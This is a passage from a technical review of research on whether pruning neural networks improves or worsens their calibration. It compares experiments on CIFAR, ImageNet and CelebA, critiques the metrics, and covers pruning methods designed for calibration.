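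An invented example shows why larger logits help on the training data but can hurt on new data. Suppose a network gives every image the same three logits, though which class gets which logit varies, and training multiplies them first by two and then by four. When the network is wrong, the true class always has the second-highest logit.

| Logits | Confidence | NLL when right | NLL when wrong | Average NLL at 90% accuracy |
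|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.41 | 0.51 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 2.14 | 0.34 |
| 8, 4, 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.42 |

If the network classifies every training image correctly, only the "when right" column applies during training, and larger logits always lower the NLL. If the network is 90% accurate on test images, the average NLL is lowest near the middle row, where confidence is close to accuracy. Increasing the logits further raises the average NLL, because the added loss from confident mistakes outweighs the small reduction from correct predictions.

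Real training runs show a similar pattern. When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, test error and test NLL both dropped immediately after they cut the learning rate (the size of each training step) at epoch 250. Test NLL then rose for the rest of training, while test error fell from 29% to 27%. Stopping earlier would have given better probabilities but a less accurate classifier.

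Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, traced this rise in NLL to misclassified test images. After epoch 150 of training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, NLL kept falling for correctly classified test images and rose only for misclassified ones. ECE rose at the same time.

They also measured the size of the weights in the last layer, which produces the logits. For comparison, they trained networks with focal loss, which puts less emphasis on images the network already classifies confidently. The ordinary network's last-layer weights were smaller at first but overtook those of the focal-loss networks between epochs 150 and 250, as the networks were becoming miscalibrated.

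Guo and colleagues also varied four features of the network or its training:

| Change | Network | Effect on ECE | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More layers | ResNet with 64 filters per layer | Rises substantially | Can improve |
| More filters per layer | 14-layer ResNet | Rises substantially | Can improve |
| Adding batch normalisation | 6-layer convolutional network | Rises | Improves slightly |
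| More weight decay | 110-layer ResNet | Keeps falling | Improves, then worsens |

The effects of depth and width support the second premise directly, since both add weights. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals passing between layers, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, leave the number of weights almost unchanged. Their effects suggest that a network's confidence also depends on the size of its weights and how training proceeds. Guo and colleagues say they can't claim that any of these factors causes miscalibration.

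The effect of size is weaker in newer networks. Minderer and colleagues found that larger members of most families had slightly higher ECE on ordinary images, but calibration depended more on the family than on size. For example, no ResNet in their study, whatever its size, was both as accurate and as well calibrated as the vision transformers. Under distribution shift, the larger networks in most families were better calibrated than the smaller ones.

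Even the direction of the size effect can depend on the measurement. After temperature scaling, the more accurate ResNets in the study had higher ECE with some numbers of bins and lower ECE with others. Using many bins makes the more accurate networks look better by comparison, because ECE's upward bias affects them less.

### Overconfidence without surplus capacity

Removing surplus capacity might not remove all the overconfidence. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) prove in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that logistic regression, a two-class model with one weight per input variable, is overconfident even when there are far more training examples than weights. They assume that the data come from a logistic model and that training uses no regularisation.

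With $d$ weights and $n$ training examples, both large, the gap at any predicted probability $p$ above 0.5 is approximately

$$p - P(Y = 1 \mid \hat{f}(X) = p) \approx C_p \cdot \frac{d}{n}$$

where $\hat{f}$ is the fitted model and $C_p$ is a positive number that doesn't depend on $d$ or $n$. Part of the reason is that the fitted weights contain some noise from the training sample. Inputs that receive the same score therefore have different true probabilities, and the noise makes the average of those probabilities less extreme than the score. Regularisation that shrinks the weights generally reduces the error.

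The formula also gives some reason to expect pruning to reduce overconfidence. If half the input variables were irrelevant, removing them before training would halve $d/n$ and therefore the overconfidence. But pruning a neural network uses the trained weights to decide what to remove, so the theorem doesn't determine how much the network's confidence would fall. Bai and colleagues also construct a two-class model for which training produces underconfidence at some probabilities, so even simple models aren't always overconfident.

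### Smaller logits or more training

Pruning might reduce overconfidence by shrinking the logits. Each logit is a weighted sum, and setting some of its weights to zero will often make it smaller, as happened in Zhou's collision-warning model. But magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights first, so the effect may be slight at moderate sparsity. If a layer's weights are normally distributed with mean zero, the smallest 50% contribute only 7% of the sum of squared weights, while the smallest 90% contribute 56%.

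Fine-tuning can also undo any reduction in overconfidence. It usually minimises the same NLL as the original training, so if the pruned network can still classify nearly all the training images correctly, it can again reduce its loss by enlarging its logits.

Any benefit might also come from the retraining rather than the missing weights. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, separated these two effects on test error. They pruned five networks in rounds, each time removing 20% of the remaining weights and then repeating most of the original training schedule. They compared the results with dense networks given the same extra training but no pruning, and with narrower dense networks given only the ordinary amount of training.

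| Alternative to pruning | Standard labels | Some training labels randomly changed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training, no weights removed | As accurate as pruning, or more so | Less accurate in 9 of 13 cases |
| Narrower network, ordinary training | Less accurate for 4 of 5 networks | At most 2.1 points less accurate |

With standard labels, the whole benefit came from the extra training. Removing weights from a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 did not detectably change test error until fewer than 1% of them were left.

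Jin and colleagues' results on training loss raise a problem for the third premise, although they didn't measure calibration. They grouped the training images by how strongly each was likely to influence what the network learned. At the sparsity with the lowest test error, the pruned network's training NLL was no higher than the dense network's in any group. Guo and colleagues link low training NLL to overconfidence. If they are right, moderate pruning with retraining might make a network more confident rather than less. Attributing better calibration to pruning therefore requires the same control, a dense network with equal extra training.

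### Less fitting of wrong labels

Removing weights did matter when Jin and colleagues gave some training images random wrong labels. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, dense networks given extra training had test errors 3.6 to 34.2 percentage points higher than pruned networks. The dense networks had memorised the wrong labels almost as well as the correct ones (training NLL differed by 0.03 to 0.13), while the pruned networks had learned the correct labels much better than the wrong ones (a difference of 1.38 to 2.97).

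This is the best evidence for the third premise, because a network that memorises wrong labels learns to be confident in them. However, the narrower dense networks had a similar advantage, so the advantage seems to come from having fewer weights rather than from pruning itself.

Removing only some of the surplus weights can make matters worse. He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Double Descent*, trained networks on data with 20% to 80% wrong labels and followed their accuracy as sparsity increased. They found four phases:

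1. At low sparsity, the network performs about as well as the dense one.
2. As sparsity rises, test accuracy falls even though the network still fits the training labels. It has barely enough capacity to memorise them all, and overfitting is at its worst.
3. At high sparsity, the network can no longer memorise the wrong labels, and test accuracy rises, often well above the dense network's.
4. At extreme sparsity, the network loses useful information too, and both training and test accuracy collapse.

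Test error therefore rises, falls and rises again, which is why the pattern is called sparse double descent. He et al. saw it with several retraining methods, and even when they removed weights at random.

They also tested whether removing weights was what prevented memorisation. They took a network from the third phase, restored the removed weights at zero and continued training at a low learning rate. The network soon overfitted badly, which showed that sparsity had kept it from memorising the wrong labels.

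### Calibration during sparse double descent

*Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise* (Arora, Irto and colleagues, 2023) measured calibration as well as accuracy. They made lottery tickets by removing 20% of the remaining weights in each round. The "best pruned" network was the one with the lowest test error in the series.

Their first experiments used artificial data with two classes and 100 input variables, for which they could calculate the true probability of each class. The best pruned networks were almost perfectly calibrated. The dense networks were overconfident, and near the boundary between the classes their probabilities were wrong by as much as 0.45. But small networks trained without pruning were about as well calibrated as the pruned ones. As in Jin and colleagues' experiments with wrong labels, a small network seems to work about as well whether it comes from pruning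 or starts out small.

The results were less favourable on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. Arora and colleagues trained the networks with 20% label noise and measured ECE twice, once with the true test labels and once after adding noise to those labels.

| Dataset and network | Test labels | Dense ECE | Best pruned ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two-layer network | True | 0.052 | 0.114 |
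| MNIST, two-layer network | Noisy | 0.207 | 0.075 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | True | 0.101 | 0.122 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Noisy | 0.254 | 0.053 |

Pruning greatly reduced ECE on noisy test labels but increased it on true ones. On the true labels, the dense networks were overconfident and the pruned ones underconfident. Noise in the training labels can explain this. Suppose a picture clearly shows a horse, but similar pictures in the training data are labeled "horse" only 80% of the time. A network that has learned these frequencies will predict "horse" with 80% confidence, which is correct if the test labels contain the same errors but too low if they are all true.

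Arora and colleagues describe the pruned networks as nearly optimally calibrated on noisy labels. The ECEs of 0.075 and 0.053 are far below the dense networks' values, but much further from zero than "nearly optimally" suggests. Someone using the network usually wants to know whether its answers are right, so the true labels matter more than the noisy ones.

The sparsity that gives the lowest ECE also depends on the labels. As Arora and colleagues removed more weights, ECE rose slightly and then fell sharply. The best pruned networks were also well calibrated on noisy test labels, but with true labels, ECE was lowest for networks with high test error. In that case, choosing the sparsity by ECE would give an inaccurate classifier, while choosing it by accuracy would give an underconfident one. Arora and colleagues suggest a compromise between the two but say the result needs further study.

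Neither set of ECEs shows which network would be better after recalibration. The pruned network might have an advantage because it was often more accurate. For example, a ResNet-18 had a test error of 14.6% with 10.5 million weights and 12.8% after pruning to about 50,000.

Adding 20% label noise also makes memorisation a bigger problem than usual, so these results may overstate what pruning does with ordinary training data. Arora and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Yang and colleagues that found that a pruned ResNet-50 was overconfident on CIFAR-100. That study didn't add label noise or retrain the pruned network from its initial weights, and either difference might explain the disagreement.

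### Whether confidence falls by the right amount

Even if pruning reliably lowers confidence, calibration improves only if the gap between confidence and accuracy gets smaller. Accuracy usually changes too, so the two have to be compared at each sparsity, as in this invented example:

| Network | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.97 | 0.94 | +0.03 |
| Moderately pruned | 0.94 | 0.93 | +0.01 |
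| Heavily pruned | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

Moderate pruning reduces overconfidence because it lowers confidence by three points and accuracy by only one. Heavy pruning lowers confidence by 17 points and accuracy by four, which turns slight overconfidence into severe underconfidence. The dense network has an ECE of 0.03 if it is overconfident in every bin, while the heavily pruned network has an ECE of at least 0.10.

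Ordinary pruning is not designed to make confidence match accuracy. Magnitude pruning chooses weights by their size, and users usually choose the sparsity by how much accuracy they are willing to lose. Someone who accepts a loss of four points would pick the heavily pruned network in the table. In *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead adjust the share of weights they mask during training according to the gap between confidence and accuracy.

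The effect of pruning on calibration depends as much on the network's initial calibration as on how much its confidence and accuracy change. If ConvNeXt is underconfident in every bin on ImageNet, its accuracy of 86.2% and ECE of 0.094 imply an average confidence of about 77%. If the same moderate pruning lowered its confidence by three points and its accuracy by one, its gap (confidence minus accuracy) would widen from −0.094 to −0.114.

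Accuracy can also fall faster than confidence, which makes the network more overconfident even though its confidence has dropped. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* suggests that a fall in both confidence and accuracy may explain why calibration got worse in its pruned language models.

A user could try several sparsities and keep the one with the smallest gap, but this requires labelled data not used in training. With 500 labelled images, an accuracy of 0.93 has a standard error of about 0.011, so the gaps of +0.03 and +0.01 in the table would be hard to tell apart. The user could instead fit a temperature to the dense network on the same images, which would roughly close its gap without losing a percentage point of accuracy.

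## Experiments on pruned image classifiers

Most experiments on pruned image classifiers compare expected calibration error (ECE) before and after pruning without recalibrating either network. In several, pruning lowered ECE, but the result depended on the pruning method, the sparsity and the test images.

### Weight, filter and channel pruning on CIFAR-10

Mitra and colleagues tested three ways of pruning a trained network. One removes individual weights, and the other two remove filters or channels. A filter is a small block of weights that a convolutional layer slides across the image, and a channel is the map of responses the filter produces.

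Each dense network was trained on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs, pruned by 10% to 70% in steps of ten points, and then fine-tuned for 40 epochs. Every experiment was run three times, and ECE was measured with ten bins on the 10,000 test images.

| Method | What it removes | Network | ECE compared with the dense network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | Smallest weights in the whole network | VGG-19, ResNet-110 | Lower at every ratio up to 70% |
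| Filter pruning | Filters with the smallest weights in selected layers | VGG-16, ResNet-110 | Lower or similar up to 50% |
| Channel pruning | Channels with the smallest scaling factors | VGG-19 | Lower or similar up to 40% |
| Channel pruning | Channels with the smallest scaling factors | ResNet-164 | Lower or similar up to 50% |

Beyond those ratios, filter and channel pruning lost their advantage, although Mitra and colleagues say that ECE did not rise substantially above the dense network's.

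The paper's abstract claims that pruning "substantially improves" calibration, but the results section says only that high pruning ratios don't affect calibration and that weight pruning "can even enhance" it. The conclusion says that the experiments found no negative effect. The evidence for an improvement therefore comes mainly from weight pruning on two networks. The paper plots ECE as curves without stating the values in its text, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

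Small differences between the curves may be noise. If each of the ten bins holds 1,000 predictions, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.006 between confidence and accuracy in a perfectly calibrated bin with confidence 0.95. The paper describes its bins as equal-mass, but its formula for ECE uses equal-width bins, which would put most of a confident network's predictions in the top bin.

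The filter-pruning ratios are also misleading. Mitra and colleagues pruned seven of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers, including all the largest ones. Removing a filter also removes the next layer's weights that apply to its output. With the standard layer sizes, a 50% ratio removes about 64% of the network's convolutional weights. In ResNet-110, they pruned only some of the small first-stage layers, so a 50% ratio removes about 2% of the weights. The ResNet-110 result is therefore almost no evidence of how heavy pruning affects calibration.

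The paper doesn't mention giving the dense networks the 40 extra epochs that the pruned ones received. This could bias the comparison in either direction. If longer training makes networks more overconfident, as the experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest, the extra epochs would raise the dense networks' ECE and make pruning look better. But those epochs used the lowest learning rate, and it is hard to predict how they would affect a dense network that had already trained at that rate for 40 epochs.

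Mitra and colleagues report neither average confidence nor a proper score, so their results don't show whether the remaining error is overconfidence or underconfidence, or whether any refinement was lost.

### Pruned networks on damaged images

Mitra and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. At each level, they averaged accuracy over all 15 kinds.

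After weight and filter pruning, average accuracy on damaged images was about the same or slightly better. The same was true of channel pruning for VGG-19, but ResNet-164 became less accurate once the pruning ratio reached about 60%. ECE was similar to the dense network's or lower for every method, pruning ratio and severity of damage, but the improvement was no clearer than on clean images.

Damage to the images affected accuracy and calibration far more than pruning did. Accuracy fell from above 90% on clean images to below 55% at the highest severity, and ECE rose to more than five times its original value. A pruned network with a slightly lower ECE on clean photographs would still give very unreliable confidence scores in heavy fog.

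### One pruning method helps while two others hurt

Mantowksy, Mualla and colleagues, in *DNN Pruning and Its Effects on Robustness* (2023), found that the choice of pruning method can reverse pruning's effect on calibration. They pruned a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100 with three methods that remove filters. HRank removes filters whose responses contain little independent information, L1-norm pruning removes those with the smallest weights, and soft filter pruning sets filters to zero during training but lets them recover.

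The dense network had an accuracy of 71.3% and an ECE of 12.6%. After HRank pruned it by 50%, accuracy was about two points lower and ECE was 35% lower, at about 8.2%. If both networks were overconfident in every bin, these figures imply that average confidence fell from about 84% to 77%, which is more than accuracy fell, so the gap between them narrowed.

At a pruning ratio of 70%, HRank reduced ECE by 77%, to about 2.9%, but accuracy had begun to fall significantly from a ratio of 55%. Mantowksy and colleagues interpret the lower ECE as better awareness of the network's low accuracy. This fairly describes top-label calibration, but a lower ECE doesn't make the pruned network's probabilities more useful than the dense network's. Guo and colleagues showed on another CIFAR-100 network that temperature scaling can reduce ECE by a similar amount without losing accuracy.

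The other two methods had the opposite effect. From a pruning ratio of 25%, accuracy fell substantially and ECE rose rapidly, so confidence evidently didn't fall as fast as accuracy. Mantowksy and colleagues say that why the methods differ needs investigation. Unequal retraining is one possible reason, since the paper doesn't say how much each network received. At a ratio of 80%, accuracy was below 5%, which suggests that retraining did little to restore it.

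They also compared heatmaps that show which pixels influenced each prediction. For HRank, the correlation between the dense and pruned networks' heatmaps stayed almost constant up to a pruning ratio of 55%. For the other methods, it fell steadily as pruning increased. HRank therefore improved calibration while the network still relied on much the same parts of the image. This is consistent with a change in the scale of the logits, which post-hoc calibration could also make, but the heatmap comparison isn't enough to establish that.

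In a further test, HRank removed 25% of SSD, an object detector. ECE fell by nearly 10% in relative terms, and accuracy fell by less than 1%. The detector discards detections with confidence below 0.3, so this ECE covers only the rest.

The paper's definition of ECE compares the accuracy in each bin with the bin's centre instead of its average confidence, which can hide overconfidence. With ten bins, the top bin has a centre of 0.95. If its predictions have an average confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.94, the measured gap is 0.01, although the real gap is 0.05. Pruning that only shifts confidence scores within a bin wouldn't change the measured confidence.

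### Lottery tickets can lose calibration before accuracy

*Can You Win Everything with a Lottery Ticket?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) assessed lottery tickets on distribution shift, uncertainty, interpretability and the shape of the loss around the trained weights, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

They conclude that a ticket with an appropriate sparsity, for example 20% to 99.08%, can match or beat the dense network in all four areas. Each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, so this range corresponds to one to 21 rounds. They also found that uncertainty and some kinds of distribution shift were more sensitive to pruning than the other properties.

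A blog post reviewing the paper, also titled *Can You Win Everything with A Lottery Ticket?*, gives more detail on the calibration results, which were measured with ECE, NLL and, for some settings, static calibration error. At very high sparsity, it was harder to beat the dense network on calibration than on accuracy. The sparsest ticket that still matches the dense network's accuracy may therefore have worse calibration.

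The sparsity at which tickets stop beating the dense network varies across the paper's measures. Good results were harder to get on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and a large Wide ResNet tolerated more pruning than the much smaller ResNet-20. The paper's overall comparison uses tickets that keep about 33% of the weights on CIFAR and 51% on ImageNet. These tickets went through only five and three rounds of pruning, respectively, so their success is weak evidence of how a ticket that keeps 1% of the weights would perform.

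The post attributes the difference to training with cross-entropy, which it says relates more to accuracy than to calibration. Overfitting to the training images is a more likely cause, because cross-entropy is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), a proper scoring rule.

Networks with randomly chosen masks, or masks chosen before training, were better calibrated than lottery tickets but had mediocre accuracy. They may have been unable to fit the training images closely enough to become as overconfident. But their lower accuracy makes their ECE hard to compare with the tickets'.

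### Convolutional networks and a vision transformer

Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of experiment to a vision transformer in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They made lottery tickets from ResNet-18, VGG-11 and a small transformer called ViT-tiny, all trained on CIFAR-10. They repeated the cycle of training, pruning and resetting for 20 levels of sparsity, until about 1.2% of the parameters remained. Every ticket trained for 160 epochs, the same as the dense network, so extra training doesn't explain the differences.

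They did this with ordinary networks and with Bayesian ones, which replace each weight with a probability distribution and average the predictions from several random draws. The calibration trends were largely the same whichever rule selected the weights to remove:

| Network | Calibration error as sparsity increased |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Fell at high sparsity |
| ViT-tiny | Fell at high sparsity |
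| VGG-11 | Stayed constant |

Most tickets matched the dense network's accuracy up to about 90% sparsity, but performance fell at very high sparsity, so calibration improved largely where accuracy was getting worse. One pruning rule that also removed weights with little uncertainty worked badly on the Bayesian transformer, where calibration error dropped sharply as accuracy fell. That drop in error may just mean that the network became less confident as it lost its ability to classify.

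The measure could also exaggerate the improvement. Kuhn and colleagues use mean absolute calibration error (MACE), which averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy across bins without weighting each bin by its number of predictions. A confident network puts few predictions in the lower bins, so chance has a large effect there. In a perfectly calibrated bin at confidence 0.5, the average gap from chance alone is about 0.12 with ten predictions and 0.03 with 200. If pruning spreads the predictions more evenly, MACE can fall even if true calibration stays the same.

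The Bayesian networks had very small error bars, computed from repeated random draws of the weights. These error bars measure how much one trained network's predictions vary between draws, but not how much the result would change if the network were retrained from a different starting point.

Kuhn and colleagues also gave Bayesian networks the masks and weights of ordinary lottery tickets, then trained the networks. They kept the better calibration that Bayesian training provides. The improvement came from the Bayesian training, while the tickets reduced the computation it required.

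An earlier paper, *Sparse Deep Learning* (2021), also found that sparse networks tended to have lower ECE but worse accuracy than a dense one. According to Mitra and colleagues, it tested ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 at sparsities of up to 20%. Removing so few weights would not normally reduce accuracy, so the 20% may refer to the share of weights kept.

### Better calibration with equal training and no loss of accuracy

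Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) report the clearest improvement in calibration in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*. They trained ResNet-18 on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, to predict 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "smiling" and "wearing a necktie". In the main experiments, they gradually removed the smallest weights during training, starting after the tenth epoch. They trained both dense and sparse networks for 100 epochs, with five random starts each.

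| | Dense | 99.5% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 91.1% |
| AUC | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Average ECE | 0.054 | 0.013 |
| Predictions of an attribute's rarer value, relative to its true frequency | 0.90 | 0.81 |

AUC measures how well the scores rank examples with an attribute above those without it. ECE fell by about three quarters while accuracy rose slightly. The dense network was overconfident, and pruning roughly doubled the share of predictions with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

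At 98% sparsity, the pruned network had higher accuracy (91.5%) and AUC (81.5%) than the dense one. Temperature scaling would not remove the difference in AUC, because with only two outcomes it doesn't change how examples rank. This suggests that some benefit of pruning could remain after recalibration, although AUC is not a proper score and doesn't measure refinement error directly.

These results don't show that pruning an already trained network would help as much, because the weights were removed during training. However, Iofinova and colleagues also experimented with pruning a trained dense network, and report that the results supported their conclusions. A small dense network might also be as well calibrated as a sparse one, as Arora and colleagues found on artificial data.

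The improvement depended on training all 40 attributes together. When Iofinova and colleagues trained a separate network for each of seven attributes, the dense networks were already less confident, and pruning hardly changed their confidence. The same pruning method on the same photographs can therefore affect confidence very differently, depending on how confident the dense network was.

The sparse network also predicted rare attributes less often, which can happen even with good calibration. If a face has a 30% chance of having some attribute, a calibrated network should assign the attribute a probability of 30%, and with a threshold of 50% it will predict that the attribute is absent. A less certain network will make more such predictions and miss more of the rare cases. At sparsities of 95% and above, the networks also exaggerated associations between some attributes and categories such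 as sex and age, which an average ECE doesn't reveal.

### Pruned ImageNet networks on new tasks

Misra, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering the Hidden Cost of Model Compression*, found the opposite when they moved pruned networks to new tasks. They adapted ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet to eight datasets, including CIFAR-10, traffic signs and pet breeds. They used visual prompting, which keeps the network's weights fixed, learns a border of pixels to add to every image, and matches each new class to one of ImageNet's classes.

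The sparse networks were lottery tickets or were trained with AC/DC or RigL. AC/DC, which alternates between dense and sparse training, produced networks at 80%, 90% and 98% sparsity. RigL, a form of dynamic sparse training, produced networks at 80%, 90% and 95% sparsity. The dense network had the lowest ECE on all eight datasets, whatever the pruning method. Calibration usually got worse as sparsity increased, and RigL networks were typically the worst calibrated.

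On most datasets, the lottery tickets' ECE stayed around 10%, but on pet breeds even the least sparse ticket exceeded 20%. This poor calibration was not apparent from accuracy on the original task, ImageNet, where most of the tickets were more accurate than the dense network.

Misra and colleagues examined the tickets' right and wrong answers separately. As sparsity increased, confidence in the right answers fluctuated. The probabilities for wrong answers stayed as far from uniform as the dense network's or moved further away, so the sparse networks did not become less confident in their mistakes.

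The experiment tests transfer as well as pruning. Pruned networks were generally less accurate on the new tasks, and their weights could not adapt. If accuracy falls while confidence stays high, ECE rises. Retraining the weights on each new dataset might have given a different result.

The same study also tested quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits. Reducing the precision from 32 bits to as few as 2 left ECE the same or lowered it. But the quantized networks were small vision transformers and the pruned ones were ResNets, so the architecture could account for some of the difference between quantization and pruning.

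### Why the studies disagree

In this table, "recalibrated baseline" means a dense network with post-hoc calibration. The row for Arora and colleagues covers their experiments with wrong training labels.

| Study | Model and data | Pruning type | Sparsity or ratio | Retraining | Metric | Effect on calibration | Recalibrated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitra and colleagues | VGG and ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 10–70% | 40 epochs of fine-tuning | ECE | Better | No |
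| Mitra and colleagues | VGG and ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Filters, channels | 10–70% | 40 epochs of fine-tuning | ECE | Better or similar up to 40–50% | No |
| Mantowksy and colleagues | VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | Filters | Up to 85% | Not stated | ECE | Better with HRank, worse with two other methods | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Several networks, CIFAR and ImageNet | Lottery tickets and other sparse networks | 20–99.08% | From early weights (tickets) | ECE, SCE, NLL | Similar or better at suitable sparsities | Unclear |
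| Kuhn and colleagues | ResNet-18, VGG-11 and ViT-tiny, CIFAR-10 | Lottery tickets | Up to 98.8% | 160 epochs from initial weights | MACE | Better at high sparsity, but flat for VGG | No |
| Iofinova and colleagues | ResNet-18, CelebA | Weights, during training | 80–99.5% | Same total training as dense | ECE | Better with joint training | No |
| Misra and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet to eight datasets | Lottery tickets, AC/DC, RigL | Up to 98% (AC/DC) | Weights fixed during transfer | ECE | Worse | No |
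| Arora and colleagues | Two-layer network on MNIST, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Lottery tickets | Lowest test error | From initial or early weights | ECE | Worse on true labels, better on noisy ones | No |

The dense network's confidence before pruning explains part of the disagreement. Pruning improved calibration when it reduced the confidence of an overconfident network, as with HRank and the jointly trained CelebA networks. Separately trained CelebA networks were less confident before pruning, and pruning changed their confidence little.

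Fine-tuning may explain why L1-norm filter pruning of VGG-16 harmed calibration in one study but not in another. Mitra and colleagues fine-tuned for 40 epochs and saw no increase in ECE up to a pruning ratio of 50%, while Mantowksy and colleagues saw a rapid increase from 25%. The datasets also differ, and CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, which makes errors more likely. Varying only the amount of fine-tuning, on one dataset, would show how much of the difference fine-tuning causes.

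The studies are harder to compare at equal sparsity than they appear in the table. A 50% filter ratio can mean removing 64% of a network's weights or 2%. Misra and colleagues label some of their plots "sparsity" when they mean the percentage of weights kept, so 20% on those plots is 80% sparsity in the usual sense. Reading such labels literally could reverse the apparent trend.

Apart from those on damaged images, most of the favourable results come from test images that resemble the training data. Misra and colleagues instead used frozen networks to recognise new classes, and Arora and colleagues trained on labels that were often wrong. Their results are compatible with a benefit on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, because removing weights can reduce overconfidence on familiar data and still leave a network less able to handle a new task.

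Some of the apparent benefit may also come from comparing networks of different accuracy. HRank at 70% and the sparsest tickets from Kuhn and colleagues had lower calibration error, but they were less accurate. The CelebA result is more convincing because accuracy didn't fall.

The missing recalibrated baseline affects both the favourable and the unfavourable results, because temperature scaling might remove the dense network's disadvantage on CIFAR-10 or the pruned network's disadvantage after transfer. Kim separately objects that the studies by Mitra and by Chen evaluate a sparse network as a new model rather than as a replacement in a system whose confidence threshold is already fixed.

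*Confidence under Visual Token Pruning* (2026) tested recalibration on pruned models that answer questions about pictures. Token pruning discards parts of the encoded image instead of weights. Fitting a separate temperature to each pruned model brought every ECE to 0.07 or less on a set of yes-or-no questions, but it didn't improve how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, a model pruned with FastV still scored 0.674, compared with 0.801 for the unpruned model.

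## Training and pruning methods designed for calibration

Ordinary pruning of vision models ignores confidence, so any change in calibration is a side effect. Some researchers instead make calibration an aim of the process. They usually combine sparsity with another ingredient, such as an extra loss, random noise or the averaging of several networks, and that ingredient might improve a dense network just as much. Separating the two effects takes four networks: a dense one and a sparse one, each trained with and without the ingredient. Most studies leave out the dense network trained with it. (Shihab and colleagues' *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* has a different aim, the guarantees of conformal prediction.)

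### Calibrating the dense network before pruning

Magnitude pruning keeps the largest weights. In *Calibrate and Prune*, Venkatesh, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2020) suggest that these weights are the most useful but also the most likely to cause overconfidence. They therefore trained the dense network with methods that discourage overconfidence before using its weights to choose a lottery ticket. In each pruning round, they removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values after one epoch, and trained again.

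They tried five additions to ordinary training:

- **Mixup** blends two training images and their labels. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has target probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which teaches the network to give less extreme answers.
- **Variance-weighted calibration** runs each image through the network several times with dropout, which switches off random units. The more the predictions vary, the more strongly the loss pulls the probabilities towards uniform.
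- **Likelihood-weighted calibration** uses the same pull but sets its strength by whether the prediction is right.
- **Marginal distribution alignment** penalises a network that gives some classes more probability than others on average.
- **Normalized bin assignment** penalises an uneven spread of predictions over the confidence bins.

For image $i$ with true class $y_i$ and average predicted probabilities $p_i$, the likelihood-weighted loss is

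$$-\log p_{i,y_i} + \lambda\,\beta_i\,D(u\,\|\,p_i)$$

where $D(u\,\|\,p_i)$ measures how far the prediction is from the uniform distribution $u$, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. The weight $\beta_i$ is 1 if the prediction is wrong and one minus the confidence if it is right. A correct prediction with confidence 0.9 therefore feels only a tenth of the pull that a wrong one does.

The normalized bin assignment penalty favors an even spread of predictions across confidence bins. But a network with 95% accuracy should put most of its predictions in the top bins, and an even spread would make it severely underconfident, so the penalty can help only if it is weak.

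On two easy datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the additions made little difference to a small network, and more dropout lowered its accuracy. Venkatesh and colleagues think the network was already well calibrated. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the tickets gained 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points in accuracy. Calibration improved at every level of sparsity, although the paper shows ECE, NLL and Brier scores only as curves. Mixup and the two dropout-based losses helped most.

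The gains were larger when the researchers found a ticket on one set of images and retrained it on another. Accuracy rose by about one point when the two sets were halves of CIFAR-10, and by 10 to 12 points on images damaged by fog, frost and snow, where calibration also improved. Unlike in the usual test of distribution shift, the tickets were trained on 9,000 damaged images before being tested on another 1,000. The result therefore suggests that the chosen weights suit new data, not that a network trained only on clean photographs would give reliable confidence scores on foggy ones.

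These comparisons all use tickets of equal sparsity, so the gains come from the added training methods, not from removing weights. Venkatesh and colleagues credit a better choice of weights, but this is uncertain because they don't say which loss they used to retrain the tickets. If retraining also used mixup, for example, mixup could have improved the tickets' calibration directly. They also don't compare any of the five methods with temperature scaling.

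### Networks that are sparse from the start

A network that was never dense might seem less likely to become overconfident. Lei, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating the Rigged Lottery*, found the opposite for ResNet-50. They measured its ECE after training with SET, a form of dynamic sparse training that regularly drops the smallest weights and activates others at random:

| Sparsity | 0% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
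|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.038 | 0.043 | 0.042 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.084 | 0.093 | 0.106 | 0.129 | 0.128 | 0.087 |

(The paper labels both rows "CIFAR-100", but its text makes clear that one of them is CIFAR-10, evidently the one with the lower errors.)

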